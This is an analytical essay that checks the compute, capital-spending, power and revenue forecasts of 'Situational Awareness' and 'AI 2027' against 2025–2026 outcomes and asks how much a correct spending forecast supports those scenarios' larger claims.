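A spending forecast can get the total right with too few chips if its price per chip is too high. The hardware part of Dean's 2026 forecast may be an example. His 25 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at $20,000 each come to $500 billion, almost the same as IDC's $497 billion. But if buyers receive 35 million H100e, IDC's total works out to only $14,200 each, and Dean's chip count would be 29% too low and his price 41% too high.

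### Counting the chips

Chip makers do not consistently publish their sales, so the best counts are estimates from revenue, prices and occasional disclosures. Quarterly figures from Epoch AI add up to 9.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for the first nine months of 2025. For the fourth quarter, Voronoi's *Ranked* lists 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google and about 580,000 from AMD, Amazon and Huawei together, which brings the total for the year to 14.2 million.

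The nine-month figures predate a correction that lowers the total slightly. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Trainium2, an Amazon AI chip, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes. Spreading the cut evenly over 2024 and 2025 gives about 13.8 million H100e for 2025 and 5.2 million for 2024, so Dean's 5 million for 2024 was very close.

No full-year count exists yet for 2026, so the figure for that year is a projection. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which gives roughly 35 million H100e for 2026. Google's TPU shipments grew at about that rate, from about 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Growth of 2.2-fold would give about 31 million for the year, and growth of 2.7-fold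 would give about 38 million. The lower end is possible because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

Dean and Epoch convert chips to H100e differently, but this barely affects the comparison for 2025. Both treat an Nvidia B200 as about 2.5 H100s, but Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, such as the H20 that Nvidia made for China. Those weaker chips were about 12% of Epoch's total in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025.

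Dean was right about what would limit production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the supply of processor dies. Output still grew faster than he expected.

### The chips implied by *Situational Awareness*

Situational Awareness gives 5–10 million H100e for 2024 and "10s of millions" for 2026. The 2026 figure is too vague to score directly, but the electricity column in the same table makes it more precise. Aschenbrenner allows 1 kilowatt per H100e, so 5–10 million chips need 5–10 gigawatts. Running all year, they would use 1–2% of the 4,250 terawatt-hours that the United States generates annually, which matches his figure for 2024. His 5% for 2026 is about 24 gigawatts, which implies about 24 million H100e.

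That is almost the same as Dean's 25 million. Starting from 7 million as the middle of the 2024 range, steady growth would put 2025 at about 13 million.

### The split for 2025 and 2026

The table divides each forecast of total spending by the number of H100e it forecasts. The actual costs per H100e are based on the middle estimates of worldwide AI investment, $490 billion and $890 billion, so they include buildings and power.

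| | AI 2027, for 2025 | AI 2027, for 2026 | Aschenbrenner, for 2025 | Aschenbrenner, for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast units (millions of H100e) | 11 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Actual units (2026 projected) | 14 | 35 | 14 | 35 |
| **Quantity part of log error** | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.07 | −0.38 |
| Forecast cost per unit ($) | 36,400 | 24,000 | 21,100 | 20,800 |
| Actual cost per unit ($) | 35,000 | 25,400 | 35,000 | 25,400 |
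| **Cost part of log error** | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.51 | −0.20 |
| **Log error of spending** | −0.20 | −0.39 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

For Dean's 2025 forecast, for example, ln(11 / 14) is −0.24 and ln(36,400 / 35,000) is +0.04, which add up to −0.20. The parts of his 2026 error add up to −0.40 instead of −0.39 because of rounding.

The quantity part of the 2026 error is negative for both scenarios at any total from 31 million to 38 million units. The cost part is less certain. At 31 million units, the actual cost would be about $28,700 per unit, and cost would explain nearly half of Dean's error. The actual cost also depends on the estimate of AI investment, and would be about $19,700 per unit with the low estimate or $28,900 with the high one.

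Dean's accurate cost per unit also conceals two errors that cancel out:

| Cost per H100e ($) | AI 2027, for 2025 | Actual 2025 | AI 2027, for 2026 | Actual 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 25,000 | 22,700 | 20,000 | 16,500 |
| Buildings and power | 11,400 | 12,300 | 4,000 | 8,900 |
| Total | 36,400 | 35,000 | 24,000 | 25,400 |

Dean's 2026 hardware price was about 20% too high, and his allowance for buildings and power was too low by more than half. The actual split for 2026 assumes that hardware is 65% of AI investment, as in the earlier estimates. IDC's figure for 2025 leaves out separate networking equipment, which Dean counts as hardware, so his price error that year was probably a little smaller than it looks.

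In the earlier comparison of growth rates, Dean underestimated both the rise in chip output in 2025 and the price, but here his 2025 price looks slightly too high. Both results are correct because he started from $40,000 per H100e in 2024, whereas IDC's hardware sales imply about $29,000 for that year, and he then expected a much steeper fall than the one that followed.

Aschenbrenner's cost of about $21,000 per H100e conflicts with his own estimate for GPT-4's cluster, which works out at $50,000. At that higher cost, even 5 million H100e, the bottom of his range for 2024, would have cost $250 billion, close to the middle estimate of $240 billion and well above the $150 billion in his table. He also suggests that computing power per dollar might improve by about 35% a year. This is almost exactly what happened, as the actual cost per H100e fell from about $46,000 in 2024 to $25,400 in 2026.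 Applying that rate to $50,000 and using his implied chip counts would have given about $480 billion for 2025 and $660 billion for 2026, both much better forecasts than the ones he published.

An average cost also hides how much Google saves by designing its own chips. Excluding servers and buildings, Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia B200 at $37,000, or about $14,600 per H100e, while Google paid about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, or $4,400 per H100e.

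### How much of the 2026 increase is higher prices

In April 2026, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher prices for memory and other components (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The same equipment would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices, so the increases raised the total by about 15%.

The increase on the affected hardware was probably larger. TechRadar reports that two-thirds of Microsoft's capex in the first quarter of 2026 went to short-lived assets such as processors. If that share held all year and the whole $25 billion fell on those assets, Microsoft would pay about $127 billion for hardware that used to cost $102 billion, a rise of roughly a quarter. Microsoft cited higher component prices again in July, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*.

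Guidance for the four companies rose by about $85 billion between January and October, from $645 billion to $730 billion. Without Microsoft's new lease accounting, which removed roughly $15 billion, the rise would have been about $100 billion.

Three assumptions give a range for the part of that rise due to prices:

- **Only Microsoft's plan rose because of prices.** Prices explain $25 billion, or a quarter.
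- **Prices explain half of every company's increase.** This was roughly Microsoft's position in April, when its forecast was $50 billion above Fitzgerald's January estimate. Applying the same half to the $55 billion increase at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta gives a total of about $52 billion.
- **Prices make up 13% of every company's plan, as at Microsoft.** That would be $74 billion at the other three, more than their whole increase. Prices would then explain the entire rise, and part of the effect would already have been in their January plans.

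About half is the most reasonable estimate. It is a rough one, because Microsoft's January figure was an outsider's and not its own guidance.

Higher component prices also account for some of the scenarios' dollar errors. If every AI buyer faced the same 15% increase as Microsoft, AI investment in 2026 would have been about $773 billion at the old prices. Dean's log error would shrink from −0.39 to −0.25 and Aschenbrenner's from −0.58 to −0.44. The cost of an H100e still fell in 2026 because newer chips do more work for each dollar, but it would have fallen further without the shortage of parts.

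### Gigawatts

Dean's forecasts were too low for both chips and power, but the power forecast was further off. He expected all the world's AI chips to need 15 gigawatts in 2025 and 29 gigawatts in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they all ran at full power, roughly as much as New York State uses at peak demand.

Most of this gap comes from the equipment around the chips. Dean's forecast covers 18 million H100e and Epoch's estimate about 20 million, but that difference explains only 0.11 of the log error of −0.69. The rest comes from the power assumed per H100e. Dean allows 1,000 watts for an H100 rated at 700 watts, which adds about 43% for servers, networking and cooling. Epoch multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5. With Dean's allowance, Epoch's chips would need only about 17 gigawatts.

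A multiplier of about two may be the best compromise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that a data centre typically draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At New Carlisle, the Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana, the multiplier is 2.1 if all its chips are Trainium2s, based on Epoch AI's figures of about 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100e. Doubling the rated power puts the 2025 total at 24 gigawatts and Dean's forecast 38% below it.

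Two rough methods put the 2026 total at 50–60 gigawatts. Recent Nvidia chips need about 1 kilowatt per H100e at a multiplier of two, so 35 million more units would add 35 gigawatts. Alternatively, $890 billion would buy 28 gigawatts at New Carlisle's cost of about $32 billion per gigawatt. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* mentions a similar sum, an initial $35 billion in financing for a 1-gigawatt Anthropic deployment. Both totals are nearly twice Dean's 29 gigawatts and close to the 62 gigawatts he expected for 2027.

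Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would need power equal to 5% of US electricity production was also too low. In a footnote, he explains that the figure covers AI chips worldwide. At his own figure of 1 kilowatt per H100e, the chips sold in 2026 would need 35 gigawatts, or about 7% of US production. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. Counting only that share gives about 5%, so a reader who thought the forecast covered only chips in the United States would wrongly judge it accurate. All these percentages assume that chips run at full power all year, which overstates the electricity they use.

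His forecast for the largest single cluster was more accurate. He expected it to have about 1 million H100e, use 1 gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars around 2026. By mid-2026, New Carlisle had reached the forecast power and cost but only 70% of the computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since become the largest. A site that size can also serve customers or run several jobs at once, so its total capacity is an upper limit on what is available for one training run.

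### From spending to working computers

Companies record capex months or years before the capacity it pays for starts operating. They pay for land, buildings and power equipment first, then for chips, which still need installing. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it took weeks, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia may also record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before any cloud company receives them.

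In a fast-growing industry, even a short delay leaves a large part of the hardware idle:

**Working share = 1 / g^L**

Here g is the yearly growth factor of the total stock of chips and L is the delay in years. If the stock triples each year, a three-month delay means 76% of the chips sold so far are working, and a six-month delay means 58% are. With no growth, the share would be 100% whatever the delay.

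Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are close to this. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, but probably only 12–16 million were running. At $22,700 each, the 4–8 million not yet in use cost buyers roughly $90–180 billion.

Because chips start running months after they are sold, Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e of total capacity at the end of 2025 was too low compared with chips sold but too high compared with chips running. He forecast 40 million for the end of 2026. Sales should reach about 55 million by then, with 34–44 million running if the delay is three to six months. His forecast of available computing power could therefore turn out right even if it is too low for chips sold.

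Buildings have a longer delay, which distorts the cost per unit. If companies paid for each building a year before its chips arrived, the buildings for the 2026 chips would be covered by 2025 spending on buildings and power, about $172 billion, instead of the $310 billion spent in 2026. The full cost of a 2026 unit would fall from $25,400 to $21,500, and the cost part of Dean's error would change from −0.06 to +0.11.

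Microsoft's experience shows how long the wait can be. According to Directions on Microsoft, the company planned in October 2025 to raise its AI capacity by 80% within its financial year and nearly double its data centre footprint over two years. By July 2026 it had spent about $145 billion in that financial year, yet Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, still told customers to expect shortages. Much of the money spent in 2026 will add capacity only in 2027 or later, so the world's working computing power would keep growing for a time even if spending stopped rising.

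## Whether a correct spending forecast supports the rest of a scenario

The spending forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* only slightly support the works' larger claims, such as AI doing the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Aschenbrenner and Dean expected a bigger spending boom than most analysts did. But they did not derive their figures for 2024 to 2026 from the larger claims, and some people who rejected those claims also expected a boom.

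Anyone who argues from the spending forecast to the rest of a scenario needs four premises:

1. The forecast was close to the outcome.
2. It was risky, because other people expected less.
3. It followed from the scenario's own account of events, not from company guidance or a fitted trend.
4. Companies spent the money for the reasons the scenario gives.

The match lends much weight to the other claims only if all four are true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why:

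**Odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the claim is true / chance of a match if it is false)**

Suppose a reader gives a claim in the scenario a 20% chance of being true, and spending then matches the forecast. If a match had a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. If a match had only a 10% chance if the claim is false, the probability would rise to 60%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the chance of a match if the claim is false matters as much as the accuracy of the forecast.

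### Were the forecasts close and risky?

The forecasts were only partly correct. Aschenbrenner forecast the growth rate almost correctly, but his total for 2026 looks 44% too low. Dean's forecast was within 20% for 2024 and 2025 but looks about a third too low for 2026.

Higher spending than the scenario predicted further supports it only if AI progress is also ahead of the prediction. If AI improves at the predicted pace or slower despite the extra spending, each dollar is producing less progress than the scenario assumed.

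The scenarios' forecasts were risky compared with the analysts' consensus, which was far lower. But people who expected a large AI boom without superintelligence, the main alternative to these scenarios, made similar forecasts. McKinsey's implied figure for 2026 was closer than either scenario's, and even the sceptic Covello expected the build-out to continue.

Lifland said on AXRP that a miss on an unlikely detail proves little. A correct forecast of such a detail could prove a lot, but only if the detail was even less likely on rival views. Heavy spending was not less likely on rival views, so forecasting it correctly is not strong evidence for the rest of a scenario.

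Some people rely on the forecaster's record instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends the scenario partly because Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* had proved so accurate. It also lists some of the post's misses, including US limits on chip exports, which the post predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*. A good record is a reason to take a forecaster's other judgements seriously, but it is the best evidence for judgements on similar questions. Kokotajlo's record covers several years of ordinary AI progress, while the boldest part of *AI 2027* concerns what happens once AI does most AI research, which nobody had observed when he co-wrote it.

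### Where the figures came from

Aschenbrenner chose a round doubling rate. Dean based his world total on chip supply and his projections for individual companies on company guidance. Neither set of figures came from the scenario's account of events.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, so the later events depend on the earlier ones, including the spending, but the spending forecast doesn't depend on the later events. Dean could have published nearly the same spending figures for the earlier years even if he had thought superintelligence was a century away.

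A correct spending forecast therefore supports the scenario less than a wrong one would have weakened it. If spending had stalled at $250 billion a year, the scenario's training runs would have come late and its timeline would have been less plausible. The actual spending avoids that problem, but it does so for every other view of AI that requires a lot of hardware. Even if a match were certain under the scenario, and 70% likely if the scenario were false, seeing one would raise the scenario's odds by a factor of only 1.4.

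Spending that matched Aschenbrenner's later figures would be better evidence. He forecasts $8 trillion of AI investment in 2030, which would be hard to explain unless AI were earning enormous sums or investors expected it to very soon. An ordinary technology boom would probably fall far short of that, so a match in 2030 would be some evidence for his scenario over an ordinary boom.

### Revenue against the forecasts

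Both scenarios forecast that AI revenue would grow very quickly, and it has. Aschenbrenner overestimated one company's revenue in mid-2026, while *AI 2027* underestimated the leading AI developer's revenue. The table gives figures in billions of dollars for the AI developer with the highest revenue at each date. A run rate, or annualised revenue, is a company's current pace of sales expressed as a yearly amount.

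| Forecast | Amount | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: run rate at one large company, mid-2026 | 100 | over 65 (Anthropic, end of July) | up to +0.43 |
| *AI 2027*: leading developer's run rate, end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 (OpenAI) | −0.11 |
| *AI 2027*: leading developer's revenue, 2026 | 45 | 53–58 (Anthropic, projected) | −0.17 to −0.26 |
| *AI 2027*: leading developer's run rate, 2026 | 55 | about 81 (Anthropic, end of October) | −0.39 |

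The July figure comes from an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Anthropic's filing gives the October figure and revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company needs $11.8 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $45 billion for the year. Fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion at the October rate, or about $25 billion if growth matched the previous quarter's. These two estimates give the range in the table.

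Aschenbrenner had a company like Google or Microsoft in mind, so Anthropic is an imperfect test of his forecast. If Anthropic's revenue run rate keeps growing as it did between July and October, it will pass $100 billion around the end of January 2027, about seven months late. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* also judged revenue to be behind the forecast, using spring 2026 figures of $19–20 billion for Anthropic and about $25 billion for OpenAI. Revenue at a single company is still behind the forecast, but the gap has narrowed a great deal.

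How well *AI 2027* did depends on which company counts as the leader. OpenAI, which Dean treats as the model for OpenBrain, has grown more slowly than Anthropic. Its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). If its first quarter was similar to its second, OpenAI's 2026 revenue will be about $36 billion, a log error of +0.22 for the same forecast.

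Growth has started to slow at Anthropic too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would multiply about 4.7 times in a year. If it grew only as fast as the run rate did from July to October, it would multiply about 2.4 times.

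### Why companies are spending

Aschenbrenner expected revenue to justify the investment. Customers are paying much more for AI, but capital spending is rising faster than the cash available to pay for it. The four companies other than Oracle had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from Fitzgerald's figure of $209.1 billion for the year before. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

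Another fall of the same size would take the four companies to about minus $84 billion a year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep building. One weak quarter doesn't prove this will happen, as Alphabet's minus $9.1 billion also reflected a European Commission fine and its inventory of unsold TPU systems. Amazon's management told investors, "We can fund this plan."

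Falling free cash flow shows that companies are spending ahead of revenue, but not where they expect that revenue to come from. Executives may expect AI that can do most white-collar work, or just a large cloud business. On their latest earnings calls, they described a large cloud business. Amazon pointed to companies that want to run both AI and ordinary software on its servers, and said AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta expects the cost of running Muse, its AI model, to fall more than tenfold within a year, which would make it profitable once sales are large enough. By Fitzgerald's count, neither Amazon nor Alphabet mentioned superintelligence.

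Executives choose their words on earnings calls for shareholders, so what they leave out is weak evidence of what they privately believe. Still, the reasons they give for their spending fit a commercial boom at least as well as they fit a race to automate AI research, which is OpenBrain's main reason for building data centers in *AI 2027*.

Anthropic's accounts show demand from the buyers' side of the market. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan reports that Anthropic blames the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Anthropic is therefore buying this computing power because it is short of it, rather than to stockpile it.

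Anthropic's long-term orders are a larger bet, totaling $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, a little less than the company's annualized sales in October. After September 2027, payments average about $117 billion a year through the end of 2030, 45% above that sales rate. Current sales would roughly cover the first year's payments but leave little for salaries and other costs, and Anthropic needs further growth to cover the rest.

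The revenue part of Aschenbrenner's explanation has held up fairly well, though the revenue came later at any one company than he expected. The evidence that companies are building in order to automate research is much weaker.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

In the AI Futures Project's February 2026 grading, compute kept pace with predictions while other areas fell behind. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned compute. Averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, while a simple average of all 15 gave 75%.

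The difference comes largely from how much weight compute receives. If all seven compute predictions were exactly on pace, an overall mean of 75% implies that the other eight averaged about 53% of the predicted pace. A reader who looked only at compute would then have thought *AI 2027* was on schedule.

The team gave compute less weight because it considers compute less central to the pace of AI progress. Most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how capable AI will be for a given amount of compute, and it can track capabilities directly with other measures. This is also a good reason not to infer much from spending, which is one step further removed from capabilities than compute is.

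Results on those other measures were mixed. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, the team had forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so less than a fifth of the predicted improvement had occurred. The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* instead called progress on the same test "remarkably close", citing a score of 82% from September 2025. The two assessments probably used results from different test set-ups, and the post compared the score with the forecast level rather than measuring the improvement.

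The AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90% in August 2026, and Kokotajlo used about 75% from that range for his own forecast. The February and August gradings are not strictly comparable, because the August one dropped the predictions about compute in late 2025 and benchmarks in mid-2025. Dropping compute would tend to lower the average, while leaving out the slow benchmark results would tend to raise it.

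The August update used three measures to predict when AI would replace human programmers: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading developer. Capital spending was not among them and affects the forecast only through the growth of compute. Forecasters with the same spending data also expected very different dates. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its programmers was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for his colleague Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

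A prediction can be a fair test of a whole scenario without being relevant to its timeline. An example came up in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. The team's worst prediction was about public awareness of AI, and one team member accepted that it might not belong in the average, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves.

The team's view then changed sharply in less than three months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speed-up of its own development was about five months ahead of the scenario. Their main evidence was a report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The team calculated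 from this that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even the most aggressive version of the team's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All the authors now think an AI that could replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. If they are right, the larger claims of *AI 2027* are much more plausible than they seemed in February. But the companies' spending guidance barely changed between July and October, so it cannot explain why the authors revised their forecast. They revised it because of an estimate of how much AI contributes to research, which bears directly on when AI could replace researchers. That estimate covers only one company and has a wide range, and the authors warn that their analysis was hurried and may contain modelling errors.

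### One boom, counted many times

Five companies over three years may look like fifteen tests of a spending forecast, but they all belong to the same boom. The companies buy from the same suppliers, compete for the same customers and watch each other's plans. Each year's spending also builds on the last. A common formula gives the number of independent tests that *n* related ones are worth, where *r* is the average correlation between them:

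**Effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Fifteen tests are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones if their correlation is 0.8, or 1.9 if it is 0.5. The true correlation is unknown, but adding more companies would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent tests can never exceed 1 / *r*. The seven compute predictions in the *AI 2027* grading are also correlated, which is another reason to average them before combining them with the rest.

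Related tests still provide some evidence, and the correlation between companies was not obvious in advance, since spending could have fallen at some of them as investors lost patience. The differences between companies provide some separate evidence, but they mostly went against Dean's company projections. He correctly predicted a boom across several companies, which counts as only about one successful prediction.

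### Did the scenarios help to cause the spending?

A widely read forecast can change what it predicts. If investors put money into AI because they had read *Situational Awareness*, the match between its forecast and actual spending would partly reflect the essay's popularity rather than the accuracy of its reasoning. Aschenbrenner's investment fund is one way the essay could have affected spending, although a fund gives companies no new money directly when it buys existing shares.

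The essay and *AI 2027* are unlikely to have had a large effect on spending. Nvidia's data centre sales had risen sharply before the essay appeared, and the four largest cloud companies had announced their 2025 plans before *AI 2027* came out. In September 2024, analysts expected those companies to spend about $450 billion less in 2026 than they now plan to, a gap far too large for two publications to explain.

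The scenarios may have had a smaller effect on investment. Both forecasts were too low, so removing that effect would make them look more accurate. If the scenarios caused 10% of AI investment in 2026, or $89 billion, investment without them would have been about $801 billion, and Aschenbrenner's log error would shrink from −0.58 to −0.47. The match between forecast and actual spending would still be weaker evidence for the scenarios' other claims, because some of the money would have come from people who already believed those claims.

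Scenarios could also reduce spending. Lifland and colleagues now call for pausing or substantially slowing the development of the most advanced AI. If governments or companies slowed down because of such warnings, spending could fall below the scenario's forecast even if the scenario was right about the technology. For this reason, the AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

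### What investment reveals about executives' beliefs

Spending may show only what executives believe about AI, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from this idea and try to infer those beliefs from companies' investment choices, a method called revealed preference. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar is only just worth spending. If so, a sudden rise in investment shows how much more productive companies expect their AI equipment to become.

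In the model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity doubles, the company wants twice as many data centres. Investment then has to more than double for a while, because the company must build the extra capital as well as replace what wears out. For example, a hypothetical company with $100 billion of equipment that loses 15% of its value each year would normally invest $15 billion a year. To reach $270 billion in three years, it would have to invest about $81 billion a year, more than five times as much.

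Wachter and Wachter apply this reasoning to the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies, which rises from $155 billion in 2022 to an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. They conclude that executives expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by a factor of about 2.7. This effect is much larger than economists such as Acemoglu expect from studying which tasks AI can do.

However, a single jump of that size adds only about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. The model's most extreme outcome, 58 points, requires further jumps. Wachter and Wachter give each of these a 50% chance per year for two years, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty after looking at industry forecasts. The factor of 2.7 comes from the investment data, but the odds of the more extreme outcomes that the AI scenarios describe do not.

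The model's own mathematics shows why spending cannot easily settle those odds. Let *p* be the chance of a jump in productivity and *m* the factor by which the jump would raise the return on an extra unit of capital:

**Expected return on extra capital = normal return × [(1 − p) + p × m]**

A 50% chance of doubling the normal return and a 5% chance of multiplying it by eleven both give an expected return of 1.5 times normal. An executive who thinks a useful but ordinary boom is likely could therefore order the same number of chips as one who thinks a transformation of the economy is possible but improbable.

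The estimate of 2.7 could be too low or too high. Part of the 2022 spending was for warehouses and ordinary servers, so AI capital rose more steeply than the model assumes, and the expected jump would be larger. The estimate could be too high because a company may invest to protect the profits it already has, and the model would count that spending as optimism about productivity. If Alphabet fears losing search customers to a rival's AI, spending $200 billion may be sensible even if AI adds nothing to the industry's total profits. Covello explained the spending in a similar way in 2024.

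Executives' beliefs still have some value as evidence, because executives see orders and shortages before outsiders do. Their guidance for 2025 and 2026 was too low but much more accurate than the early analyst estimates. That advantage applies to demand over the next year or two, and gives them no special insight into whether AI will soon improve itself without human help. Even sincere expectations of demand can be wrong, as they were for the telecoms companies that spent heavily in the late 1990s.
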